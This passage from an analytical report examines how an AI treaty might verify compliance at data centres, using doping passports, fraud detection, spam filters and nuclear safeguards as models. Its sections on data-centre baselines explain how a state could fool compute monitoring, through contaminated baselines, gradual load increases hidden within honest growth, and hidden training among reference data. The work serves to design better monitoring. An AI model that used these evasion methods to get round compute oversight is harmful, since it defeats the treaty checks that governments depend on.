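A rider with a natural haematocrit of 42% could dope up to the limit and still race, while a clean rider at 51% had to stay out. *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) cites research in which 10.4% of elite male rowers were naturally above 51%.

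### What the passport measures

The Athlete Biological Passport, which cycling introduced in 2008, replaces the common limit with one for each athlete. The International Testing Agency's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026) lists three parts, which look for blood doping, steroids and growth hormone. The blood part is the oldest and relies mainly on two measurements. One is the concentration of haemoglobin, in grams per litre. The other is the percentage of red cells that are reticulocytes, young cells that the bone marrow has released in the past day or two. The OFF-score combines them:

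OFF-score = haemoglobin − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

An athlete with 150 g/L of haemoglobin and 1.0% reticulocytes scores 150 − 60 × √1.0 = 90. If the athlete later has 165 g/L and 0.36%, the score is 165 − 60 × √0.36 = 129. The second result is typical of somebody who has recently stopped taking EPO. The extra red cells are still circulating, so the body makes few new ones. During a course of EPO, the body makes more new cells and the score falls. With 155 g/L and 2.25%, for example, it is 65. The passport therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

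### How the expected range narrows

Sottas and colleagues, at the anti-doping laboratory in Lausanne, developed the statistical model behind the limits. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with an expectation and revises it after each observation. For the first sample, the expectation comes from other people of the same sex, age group, ethnic origin and type of sport. Each further sample gives more weight to the athlete's own results.

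A simplified version with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose that clean athletes' personal averages are spread around 145 g/L with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 10, and that one athlete's readings vary around his own average with a standard deviation of 5. After *n* samples, the model expects the next reading to be

*w* × (the athlete's average) + (1 − *w*) × 145, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + 0.25)

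The 0.25 is 5² divided by 10². The range that should contain 99% of clean readings extends on each side of the expected value by

2.58 × 5 × √(1 + 1/(*n* + 0.25))

For the athlete who averages 150, this gives:

| Earlier samples | Weight on the athlete's own average | Expected range for the next reading (g/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 116–174 |
| 1 | 80% | 132–166 |
| 5 | 95% | 136–164 |
| 15 | 98% | 137–163 |

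A haemoglobin reading of 165 g/L is unremarkable in an athlete's first sample but falls outside the athlete's expected range after five samples. The range narrows mostly over the early samples, and it never gets narrower than about 26 g/L, however many samples the agency takes, because an athlete's blood varies from day to day.

The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Results Management (ISRM)* flags any main marker outside the athlete's 99% range. The software also checks the last five values for unusual sequences. A flag means that a normal, undoped body would produce such a value at most one time in a hundred. It doesn't mean that the athlete has a 99% chance of having doped, although Dragčević and colleagues list probability bands in which results above 99.8% count as practically proven doping. If flags were independent, a clean athlete with 15 samples would have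 a 14% chance of at least one flag on a given marker.

### The expert panel

Because clean athletes get flagged too, an expert reviews each flagged profile without knowing whose it is. The expert weighs how likely the profile would be if the athlete had doped against how likely it would be in a healthy or sick person who hadn't. The expert then rates the profile as normal, suspicious, likely doping or likely medical condition. If the rating is "likely doping", two more experts review the profile without seeing it. All three must agree that doping is likely before the agency asks the athlete for an explanation, and they must still agree after considering that explanation.

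Zorzoli (2011), in *Biological passport parameters*, wrote that the experts had to work out a doping scenario that fitted the profile. Under the 2027 standard, they should not assume a particular scenario, since athletes don't always dope logically. A similar rule would help treaty inspectors, who might see that a site's record was abnormal long before they knew how the state was cheating.

The World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal's *Decision of the Disciplinary Tribunal* (2026) describes the full case of the Kenyan runner Hillary Chepkwony. Testers took 17 samples from him between September 2022 and January 2025. In two samples from late August 2024, his haemoglobin was within his range but his reticulocytes were too low. In the second of these, his OFF-score was also outside its range. The experts thought he had probably started a course of EPO a few weeks earlier, after his thirteenth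 sample.

Chepkwony's lawyers argued that the first of the two samples had spoiled because it spent 50 hours in transit, 16.5 of them below 2 °C. He didn't rely on a medical explanation. To guard against spoilage, the rules require that the hours between collection and analysis, plus three times the average temperature in degrees Celsius, total less than 85. This sample scored 64. Chepkwony also produced a private blood test from the same day as the second sample, but the clinic hadn't measured reticulocytes. In May 2026, about 20 months after the samples, the tribunal banned him for four years.

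Such delays are common. Cyclingnews' *Four-year ban for Giovanni Carboni in biological passport doping case* (2026) reported that Carboni was banned for abnormal values that began in 2024, after a hearing in August 2026. Although a sports tribunal can cancel results retroactively, a treaty body can't take away a state's knowledge of how to build a model.

### What changed in cycling

Extreme reticulocyte readings became much rarer in professional cycling after the passport began. From 2001 to 2007, about 10% of samples were below 0.4% or above 2.0%. Afterwards the share fell to 2–3%, even though testers had started taking samples between races, when riders are more likely to dope. From 2009, there were no readings below 0.2% or above 2.4%. Zorzoli, who worked for the UCI, regarded this as proof of a strong deterrent effect.

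Riders had also changed their readings once before without giving up doping. Until the early 2000s, many samples had high reticulocytes, which suggests that riders were taking EPO during the season. After a urine test for EPO came into use, very low readings became common. Schumacher attributes this to riders stopping EPO shortly before races. The normal readings after 2008 could come from less doping or from smaller doses that keep the markers in range, as small doses did for Ashenden's ten volunteers. Both probably happened, but we can't tell from the readings how much each contributed.

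The UCI created more than 1,000 profiles and by the end of 2010 had opened nine cases based on them. Over the same period, more than 20 riders in the programme failed ordinary drug tests after their profiles led testers to target them. So the passport had exposed more riders by guiding testing than by serving as proof. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* reports more than 180 rule violations across all sports since the passport's introduction. Schumacher also reports a 400% rise in positive EPO tests, but doesn't say how much testing increased.

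The 2019 trial in which the passport detected 91.3% of cyclists on EPO also calls for caution because it didn't use WADA's software. The researchers couldn't get it, so they imitated its model in a spreadsheet. The official version might do better or worse.

### Innocent changes

Thin air makes the body produce more of its own EPO. A meta-analysis that Dragčević and colleagues cite found that haemoglobin rises by up to about 9.4 g/L, levelling off after the equivalent of about 17 days at 2,500 metres. That is nearly two-thirds of the rise from 150 to 165 in the example. After the athlete returns to sea level, reticulocytes fall, much as they do after a course of EPO. The software allows for altitude in three broad bands, and athletes report recent stays at altitude on a form when they give blood.

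Hydration affects haemoglobin readings because they measure concentration. If the athlete's blood volume grew by 5% through extra water alone, a reading of 165 would become 157, which is inside his range. Reticulocytes are counted as a percentage of red cells, so water wouldn't change that figure, and the OFF-score would fall only from 129 to 121. A combination of markers is therefore harder to disturb by accident than any single one. Exercise also shifts fluid in and out of the blood, so testers make athletes wait after it. WADA cut this wait from two hours to one in April 2026 (Sport Resolutions, 2026).

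*Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, a review of such influences, calls the individual limits "rather robust". Banned athletes sometimes disagree, and *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* defends one whose passport had 43 valid samples. Two of his reticulocyte readings fell outside his personal range, though neither was near the limits for the general population. If each reading had a 1% chance of a false flag, a clean athlete would have about a 7% chance of two or more false flags in 43 readings. Two flags are therefore weak evidence on their own, but the experts also judge the pattern and its timing.

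### A baseline that is already distorted

The model assumes that the early samples show the athlete's natural state. If the athlete from the example had been doping steadily when testing began, his first five readings might have averaged 162 instead of 150. His expected range would then be 147–175, and a reading of 165 would pass. If he later stopped doping and returned to 150, that would pass too, so the model would flag neither the doping nor its end. On-and-off doping would be easier to notice because it makes the readings swing.

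WADA's rules deal with a contaminated baseline only after someone has discovered it. If an athlete fails a separate drug test for something that could have altered the markers, the agency can discard the old profile and start a new one without having to show that the drug visibly changed the readings. If the first sample falls outside the limits for the general population, the agency can quickly take another, but a moderate doper's sample would stay within them.

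### Customers and their accounts

Banks face a similar choice between common and personal limits. A rule that blocks every card payment above $1,000 annoys wealthy customers and lets a thief spend $900. A per-customer model compares each payment with that customer's habits, so a $400 payment for electronics at 3 a.m. may be normal for one customer and suspicious for another. At some banks, those habits include how the customer types or holds the phone.

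The model has to keep up as customers move house or have children, so it often weights recent behaviour more heavily. A simple version updates the customer's average after every payment:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest payment

If the average is $40 and the customer spends $100, the new average is $46. A bank can learn much faster than an anti-doping agency, because it sees hundreds of payments a year and can text the customer to ask whether an unusual one is genuine. A wrong guess leads only to a declined payment, so the bank needs no panel of experts.

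These models are good at noticing a sudden change of user, such as when someone tries a stolen card number in a distant country. Criminals respond by imitating the customer. Genesis Market, a criminal website that police shut down in 2023, sold stolen passwords with copies of the victims' browser settings, so that a thief's computer would resemble the victim's. In other scams, the criminal persuades the customer to send the money, so the device, location and password are all genuine, and only the recipient and perhaps the amount are unusual.

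The updating can also be a weakness. Suppose a bank flags only payments above three times the account's average. A payment just under the limit raises the average by about 20%, and ten in a row, each just under the new limit, would raise it about sixfold without being flagged. The owner of a stolen card would probably notice. But in what banks call bust-out fraud, the account holder is the criminal. He borrows and repays reliably for months, often under an invented identity, to build an accurate record that persuades the bank to raise his credit limit. Then he spends up to the limit and disappears.

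### A profile for a data centre

A baseline for a declared site might include the number and type of chips, the hourly power draw, the traffic between groups of chips and the mix of jobs in the register. A baseline for a whole country might include the chips bought, made and scrapped, and the electricity that data centres use. Inspectors could then look for changes. If a site's load used to rise and fall with its users' waking hours but now stayed flat all night, they would have reason to ask why, even if the power readings contained no recognisable sign of training.

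A long record also makes forgery harder. If an athlete submits someone else's urine, it won't match the athlete's earlier samples. In 2017 a laboratory in Cologne used long-term profiles to uncover many manipulated samples in weightlifting, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA highlights recent Athlete Biological Passport use wins*. An operator who sent inspectors false power readings would likewise have to keep them consistent for years with the site's chip deliveries, cooling and grid supply.

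The passport's first range comes from measurements of many athletes whom researchers believed to be clean. Inspectors would have no comparable group of data centres known to comply with the treaty, and the largest sites differ too much for one to serve as a baseline for another, so the first range would be wide. The review would also be less impartial, because anyone qualified to judge the profile of a giant data centre could probably guess whose it was, whereas an expert can judge a blood profile without knowing the athlete's name.

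A state that began cheating before the treaty would contaminate the baseline. If a site drew 100 megawatts when inspectors arrived, 30 of them for a forbidden project, the inspectors would record 100 as normal. They might notice a drop when the project ended, unless the state filled the gap with permitted work. A contaminated baseline also explains the result of Kimpson's experiment, in which a little hidden training among the reference recordings cut detection of one hidden run to zero. Inspectors could reduce the risk by building the baseline partly from records made before anybody expected a treaty, such as electricity bills, chip sales and satellite photographs. They could also re-run a larger share of a site's jobs than usual in the first months. A treaty could also let states admit past projects without penalty and start a new baseline, though a state that wanted to continue its project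 would have little reason to accept.

Even with a clean baseline, honest growth would make cheating harder to detect. An athlete's haemoglobin tends to return to the same level, but a data centre's load may rise for years because more people use AI. Suppose inspectors know only that honest growth at the 100-megawatt site lies between 3% and 7% a month. After a year, any load between 143 and 225 megawatts would be plausible. If honest growth was 5%, the permitted work would need 180 megawatts, and the state could add 45 megawatts of prohibited work without leaving the range. In the earlier training example, 50,000 chips drew 35 megawatts while computing, so 45 megawatts could power more than 60,000 chips.

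Updating the baseline every month would narrow the range but would let a state raise its hidden load gradually, as a bust-out fraudster raises his credit limit. Inspectors would do better to compare the load with a separate measure of legitimate demand, such as the number of users or the volume of text the models produce. Outsiders can estimate these numbers for a public service, but the state would be the only source for a military or intelligence data centre.

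## How many errors commercial detection and treaty monitoring can accept

Inspectors who judge a data centre by its power use must decide how far the load may stray from its expected level before they ask questions. A wide margin gives a cheating state room to hide a project, while a narrow one puts honest operators under suspicion. Anyone who runs a detector faces this choice, and most base it on how much harm each kind of error would do them.

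Let *p* be the chance that a suspicious case is guilty, *M* the cost of missing a guilty case and *F* the cost of acting against an innocent one. Acting does less harm on average than waiting if *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which comes to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false accusation and a miss are equally harmful, the defender should act once guilt is more likely than innocence. If a false accusation is 99 times as harmful as a miss, the defender needs to be 99% sure before acting.

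### What each field puts up with

Someone who misses a wanted email can lose a job offer, while a spam message that gets through wastes a second or two. In 1998 Mehran Sahami and colleagues built one of the first statistical spam filters, which treated a message as junk only if its estimated chance of being spam was above 99.9%. That threshold fits an *F* 999 times as large as *M*. Google said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox, and that under 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. At that rate, someone who receives 40 wanted messages a day would have at most about seven a year misfiled, and could still find them in the spam folder.

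Card issuers, by contrast, accept many false alarms to avoid missing thefts. Suppose a wrongly declined payment costs the bank $10 in fees and goodwill, and a missed theft costs it $400. The bank should then decline any payment with more than a 2.4% chance of being fraudulent, so most of the payments it declines near that limit are honest. Banks still don't try to stop every theft. The remaining losses, about 6.5 cents per $100 spent, are small compared with the fees that shops pay to accept cards.

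Banks must also look for money laundering, which means passing criminal proceeds through accounts until they look lawful. A regulator can fine a bank hundreds of millions of dollars for missing it, while a false alert takes about an hour of an employee's time, so banks end up with many false alerts. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, 19 banks said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or 4% of the alerts. At the typical bank that kept count, the authorities followed up 4% of the reports. If that held for all of the banks, the authorities followed up about one alert in 600. The institute wants lighter rules, so it benefits from showing waste. A report that nobody follows up may also still concern a real criminal.

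Anti-doping bodies do the most to protect the innocent. If their tests had a 1% false positive rate, the 238,827 tests in Olympic sports in 2023 would have produced up to about 2,400 false accusations, more than the 1,360 or so positives that laboratories reported. To keep such errors rare, WADA set the limits of one test for growth hormone so that only about one clean athlete in 10,000 should exceed them. In 2013 the Court of Arbitration for Sport still cleared the Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu because WADA hadn't shown that its limits were reliable, although the judges thought that much of the evidence pointed to doping. The gap between surveys and positive tests suggests that many dopers go free under standards like these.

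### Five false alarms a day

Treaty inspectors can't neglect either error. Suppose they watch 500 honest sites, check each one once a day and use a detector with a 1% false positive rate. In a year they would get

500 × 365 × 0.01 = 1,825 false alarms

or five a day. Now add one site that runs a forbidden training job for 90 days, and let the detector flag it on 80% of those days. That makes 72 true alarms among 1,897, so an alarm picked at random has a 3.8% chance of being real.

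A second check can make alarms much more reliable. Inspectors might follow each power alarm by re-running part of that day's work from the site's register. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it, about 18 false alarms and 58 true ones remain, so an alarm confirmed by the second check has a 76% chance of being real. Each positive check multiplies the odds of guilt by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 80 here. The odds start at about 1 to 2,000, rise to 1 to 25 after the first check and reach about 3 to 1 after the second.

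The benefit of a second check depends on the two checks failing for different reasons. If one false alarm in ten came from something that misleads both checks, such as an unusual but lawful job that draws power like training and has records too poor for a re-run, all 182 of those alarms would pass the second check. So would 1% of the others, leaving about 199 false alarms instead of 18. Two sensors on the same power cable would probably share many more errors. The second check also rejects some true alarms. Losing 14 of 72 does no harm, but if the violation lasted a single day, the chance of catching it would fall from 80% to 64%.

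Counting alarms by site also helps. Over 90 days, an honest site would average about one alarm, and the cheating site would have 72. This works well if false alarms are spread randomly across sites, but an honest site whose load follows a regular pattern could trigger as many alarms as a cheating one.

The number of false alarms matters less than what the inspectors do with them. If an analyst needs four hours to examine each one, 1,825 alarms take 7,300 hours, or about four people working full-time for a year. Eighteen site visits would also be manageable. Banks similarly take a quick look at many alerts and investigate only a few in depth. A formal accusation is the step with serious consequences, and a government hostile to the treaty might leak an ordinary alarm to force an accusation.

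### What the nuclear inspectors try to detect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. It starts by defining how large a violation it has to catch. This "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

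The second part of the goal is time. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to convert each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. Metal would take 7 to 10 days, pure compounds one to three weeks, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors plan visits around these times. They look for abrupt diversion, in which the state takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity.

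They also don't aim for certainty. The agency has long worked with high, medium and low detection probabilities of about 90%, 50% and 20%, and it usually tries to keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. These numbers determine how much work the inspectors do. If a store holds *N* containers, a state must empty *d* of them to get a significant quantity, and inspectors want a probability *P* of finding at least one empty container, they need to open about

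*n* = *N* × (1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*d*))

If a state has 1,000 containers with 0.4 kilograms of plutonium each, it would have to take 20 of them to get 8 kilograms. Inspectors would have to open about 34 containers for a 50% chance of detecting this and about 109 for a 90% chance.

Critics think the agency's quantities are too large. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, calls them "overly generous". Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that a technically advanced state could make a small bomb from about one kilogram of plutonium. That state would need only three containers, so inspectors would have to open about 536 for the same 90% chance of detection. A stricter definition of a violation can therefore add more inspection work than a higher required detection probability.

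The agency already has trouble paying to meet its present goals. According to the same slides, the number of other plants it monitors that hold weapons-relevant material has roughly tripled, to more than 900. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work if Nuclear Power Grows*, calls the timeliness goals clear but notes that they cover hundreds of very low-risk facilities and that the agency can't afford to meet them everywhere. It compensates by accepting more risk where other evidence is good. A rule reproduced in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* allows longer detection times in a country where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material. Under the agreements that give inspectors wider access, visits to an ordinary power reactor can drop from four a year to one. A treaty body for AI could likewise re-run fewer jobs in a country whose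 chip purchases it had traced completely.

### Effective verification

Treaties between nuclear powers need a different standard, since both sides keep their weapons and want to know whether the other has gained an advantage. Paul Nitze, President Ronald Reagan's arms-control adviser, gave the usual American definition in 1988, when the Senate was considering a treaty to abolish intermediate-range missiles. He considered verification effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Verification that missed a few hidden missiles could still meet this standard if they left the military balance unchanged. Governments can still disagree about which violations are significant and how much time a response would take.

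In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would need. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, though inspectors could also use the visits to spy. The United States asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. According to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a US website on defence policy, neither number came from technical experts, and each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left underground tests legal.

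Three inspections and seven were not equivalent. Suppose 50 Soviet tremors a year looked suspicious, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven a 14% chance. Anyone who wanted to catch every test would reject both. But if a useful weapons programme needed five tests in the year, the chances of finding at least one would be 28% and 55%. The chances would be higher if seismologists could rank the tremors by how suspicious they looked. So the number of inspections Washington could accept depended on whether it feared a single test or a programme.

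The same dispute has now reached AI. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda, writing with James McKeon, favors a moderate standard. Panda argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, but grants that governments find this harder as the stakes rise. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and the corresponding fears in AI are of a rogue superintelligence or an adversary who crosses some threshold first. Panda also thinks politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

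There is a good argument for accepting some undetected cheating. A government can always imagine a hidden project that no inspector would find, so no treaty can pass if it must rule out every such project. But without a treaty, a rival can run the same project openly and with less risk, so an imperfectly monitored treaty should be compared with no treaty at all. The strongest reply is that a treaty also restrains those who obey it. If one side stops and the other secretly continues, the honest side may end up worse off than if both had raced.

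The nuclear record gives the moderate side some support. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification systems for treaties on civilian nuclear material, US–Russian weapons and nuclear tests. States are known to have attempted at most a few serious violations under these systems, and inspectors or sensors detected all of them. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities, and governments tightened the rules afterwards. The record can't include undiscovered violations, but a finished nuclear arsenal is hard to keep secret for decades, so the record is better evidence against large successful violations than against small ones.

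More certain detection can also expose more of the inspected state's secrets. War on the Rocks says that the chip counts, network traffic and workload records which show that a state is complying could reveal how fast it can mobilise computing power and which sites do military work. It proposes designing the monitoring to separate the evidence of compliance from these secrets, and letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. It says this is conjecture for the largest data centres. If the evidence can't be separated from the secrets, a state may reject monitoring with a 90% chance of detecting a violation but accept monitoring with a 50% chance.

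### A significant quantity for AI

An AI treaty would need its own version of the 8 kilograms. The obvious candidate is the amount of computing needed for the smallest training run that could produce a forbidden model, which was 2 million chip-hours in the earlier example. The counterpart of conversion time is the time the diverted chips would need to finish that run.

| Chips diverted | Time to finish the smallest forbidden run | Nuclear material with a similar conversion time |
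|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 days | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal |
| 5,000 | 17 days | Pure plutonium compounds |
| 1,000 | 83 days | Plutonium in used reactor fuel |

Taking over a whole site for eight days would be an abrupt diversion, and using a few unconfirmed chip-hours a month would be a protracted one. On these numbers, monthly inspections of a site with 10,000 chips would usually come after the run was over, but at a site with 1,000 chips they could interrupt it. This is an argument for continuous sensors at the largest sites.

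The comparison fails in two ways. First, the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering skill that change slowly, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing a given model needs. If they halved it every year, the 2 million chip-hours would fall to 500,000 after two years, and 10,000 chips would finish in about two days. The treaty body would have to revise its significant quantity often, and each revision would reopen the argument of 1963. Second, eight kilograms of plutonium is roughly enough for one weapon, which seldom changes the balance between great powers, but nobody knows what a model just above the threshold would be worth. It might be slightly better than the permitted ones, or it might speed up the research that produces its successors.

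If a single missed run could give a state a decisive lead, the harm from a miss, *M*, is very large. By the rule at the start, a government for which *M* is 100 times *F* should act on any suspicion above 1%. The raw alarm in the example has a 3.8% chance of being real, so it would give that government a reason to break off the treaty, or do something worse, five times a day. Very high stakes therefore strengthen the case for several independent checks before anybody acts, though they also leave less time to run them.

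### Deterrence

Inspectors may not need to catch every violation if a modest chance of detection persuades states not to try. Suppose a state would gain *G* by cheating undetected and lose *L* if inspectors caught it in time to stop the run. *L* includes any penalty and the value of the treaty itself, which would probably collapse. If *P* is the chance of detection, cheating is a bad bet when

*P* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

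With *G* at 10 and *L* at 40, a 20% chance of detection is enough, and this is the IAEA's low level. The agency could reach it cheaply. Fishbone, in *International Safeguards*, describes a scheme in which inspectors carry out only a random fraction of possible visits. If there were 500 AI sites, 100 surprise visits a year would give each site a 20% chance of being visited, though a visit deters only if it would expose the violation.

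A state decides whether to cheat based on its own beliefs about the risks. An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s accordingly said that safeguards should be effective and that states should see them as effective. It added that detection might not be a meaningful risk without sanctions, and acknowledged that governments are very reluctant to say in advance what sanctions they would impose. A cheater knows that a treaty partner dependent on its trade may do little.

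Deterrence is much harder when cheating would give a state a decisive lead. If *G* is 1,000 and *L* is still 40, the chance of detection must be more than 96% to deter the state. If inspectors find the run only after it has finished, the state keeps its gain and also suffers the penalty, so deterrence requires *P* × *L* to exceed *G*. That is impossible with these numbers, because *P* × *L* is at most 40 even when detection is certain.

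RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) models two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, fear partly deters a state that expects to share in a catastrophe, but deterring a state that simply wants to get there first requires detection. Detection deters less as AGI appears closer, because less time remains to punish the cheat. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 units a year to a state that would gain 50 by cheating undetected. If the state expects the treaty to last 20 more years, it has 200 to lose, and a 20% chance of detection deters it. If it expects two years, it has 20 to lose, and the chance must be 71%. RAND recommends that governments agree early on measures that tie what a state gets after AGI to how it behaved before. Such measures would be hard to enforce against a state that had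 won the race.

War on the Rocks instead concludes from the same problem that a treaty is most plausible while neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, because a state that expected this would have little reason to sign. Most states under inspection would then have had a moderate *G* when they joined. But *G* could grow if one of them later made a breakthrough, and inspectors might not hear of it.

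A state in that position could also leave the treaty openly, which the IAEA booklet counts as an acceptable outcome. According to the booklet, the risk of detection should be high enough that a state set on nuclear weapons would rather do something else, such as withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, than divert material secretly. If an AI treaty had the same withdrawal clause, a state with 10,000 chips could finish the smallest forbidden run eight days after its notice expired. Its rivals would have had three months to prepare, which is more warning than monthly visits to a cheating site would give them.

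## Evaders who move to channels that nobody monitors

A state that doesn't dare to cheat at a declared site may cheat somewhere else. Displacement is the movement of evaders to channels that the detector does not cover. It can make a detector look better than it is, because harm falls in the channel that the defender watches and rises where nobody is counting. A simple ratio expresses how much of the benefit is lost:

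*D* = extra harm in other channels / harm prevented in the guarded channel

A *D* of 0 means nobody moved, and a *D* of 1 means the evaders do as much harm as before. *D* can be negative, for instance when burglars who don't know which streets have cameras avoid the whole district. Both parts of the ratio compare what happened with what would have happened without the guard, which nobody observes.

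In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures against crime, such as cameras and street lighting. They found that crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the comparisons, while in 27% it also fell in unguarded places. So displacement is not inevitable, although the burglars in such studies plan less carefully than a government would.

### Chip cards in Britain

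The magnetic stripe on an old payment card held the same data for every payment, so a thief who copied it could make a working counterfeit. A chip creates a new code for each payment, which makes a copied code useless. After British banks introduced chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s, thieves could still easily use a copied stripe in a country without chip readers, or type the card number into a website, where the chip plays no part.

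British card fraudsters seem to have moved both abroad and to remote payments. According to the card industry's figures at the time, fraud at British tills fell by more than half between 2004 and 2008. But losses from counterfeit cards, many of them used abroad, rose from about £130 million to £170 million, and losses from card-not-present fraud, in which the thief pays online, by phone or by post, rose from about £150 million to £330 million. Online shopping was growing quickly, so some of the rise in card-not-present fraud would have happened anyway.

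Counterfeiting then collapsed as other countries adopted chips. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts counterfeit losses at £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in 2025. Card-not-present losses peaked at £506.4 million in 2018 and were £423.5 million in 2025, even though the number of cases had risen by more than half. Banks now often ask online shoppers for a one-time code. Criminals trick customers into revealing these codes, but the average loss per case has fallen from £300 in 2016 to £132. In the long run, thieves who moved to card-not-present fraud didn't recover everything they had lost. Total card fraud fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025.

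### Chip cards in the United States

American banks and shops switched to chip cards about ten years later. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) compares 2015 with 2016 using card network data. Over that year, the share of in-person spending that went through a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4%. In-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Counterfeit-card fraud fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Total card fraud barely changed as a share of spending, at about 13.5 cents per $100.

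If the chips caused both changes, *D* is 1.17 / 0.77, or about 1.5, and the chips did more harm than good. But remote fraud was already growing. If it would have risen by $0.8 billion without the chips, only $0.37 billion of the increase was displacement, and *D* is 0.37 / 0.77, or about 0.5.

The longer record suggests an even smaller effect. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that on the debit card networks that handle most online payments, such as Visa and Mastercard, the card-not-present fraud rate rose by more than 2 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, and by less than that in the two years after the switch. Many other countries had seen a surge. Hayashi suggests that American firms already had fairly good defences against online fraud, and that thieves had little reason to move online. Thieves could still copy the stripe, which stayed on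 the cards, and could often use a stolen card without a PIN.

In-person fraud remained high as a result. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) reports an in-person rate on those networks of 14.2 cents per $100 in 2023, compared with 1.0 in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area. A lack of displacement can therefore be a bad sign, because evaders don't need to move if they can still use the guarded channel.

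### Persuading the owner to pay

Card security doesn't help when a criminal persuades the account holder to send the money, for instance by posing as the bank. British banks call this authorised push payment fraud, and UK Finance has comparable figures from 2020.

| UK losses | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised (stolen cards, hacked accounts) | £784m | £730m | £703m |
| Authorised (the victim sends the money) | £421m | £583m | £576m |
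| Total | £1,205m | £1,314m | £1,280m |

From 2020 to 2025, unauthorised losses fell by £80 million and authorised losses rose by £156 million, which looks like strong displacement. From 2021 to 2025, however, both fell slightly. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter after 2020, so total losses fell in real terms from either starting year. The figures measure losses rather than criminals, so they can't show whether card thieves became confidence tricksters or a different group of criminals grew.

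The shift within authorised fraud is clearer. Banks began to check whether the name a customer enters matches the account, which helps when a criminal poses as the customer's solicitor but not when the victim means to pay a fake investment firm. Scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Losses to purchase, investment and romance scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. That figure includes some scams that began years earlier, because UK Finance counts a loss only once it is confirmed.

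Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised scams. By March 2026 they had returned 88% of the money lost in cases that the rules cover, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). This protects customers, but the criminals keep what they stole. The American figures in Gerdes and colleagues exclude authorised scams by definition, so if all the thieves had switched to them, the data would have shown a steep fall in fraud.

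### Spam and blood

Scammers who can't get past an email filter can send texts or post on social media. Americans reported losing about $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text, roughly five times the 2020 figure, according to the Federal Trade Commission. In Britain, UK Finance found that 66% of authorised scams in 2025 started online, including on social media and marketplaces, 17% by phone or text, and 1% by email. Filters may have pushed scammers out of email, but the UK data start in 2022, long after email filters became good, so they can't show whether scammers moved as filters improved. Scammers may also use marketplaces because fake goods are easier to sell there.

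Laboratories introduced a urine test for EPO in 2000. Witnesses later told the US Anti-Doping Agency that riders on Lance Armstrong's cycling team had expected the test, so they stored their own blood that year and reinfused it during the Tour de France. The EPO test could not detect these transfusions because a rider's own blood contains no foreign drug.

Blood transfusions were harder to run than EPO injections because they required refrigeration, transport and medical help. In 2006 Spanish police raided a doctor's premises in Madrid and found about 200 bags of blood and plasma. Switching to transfusions had put riders out of reach of the EPO test, but it left evidence that injections don't. The blood passport later made the switch less useful, because it tracks changes in the blood that either method can cause.

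### Hidden data centres

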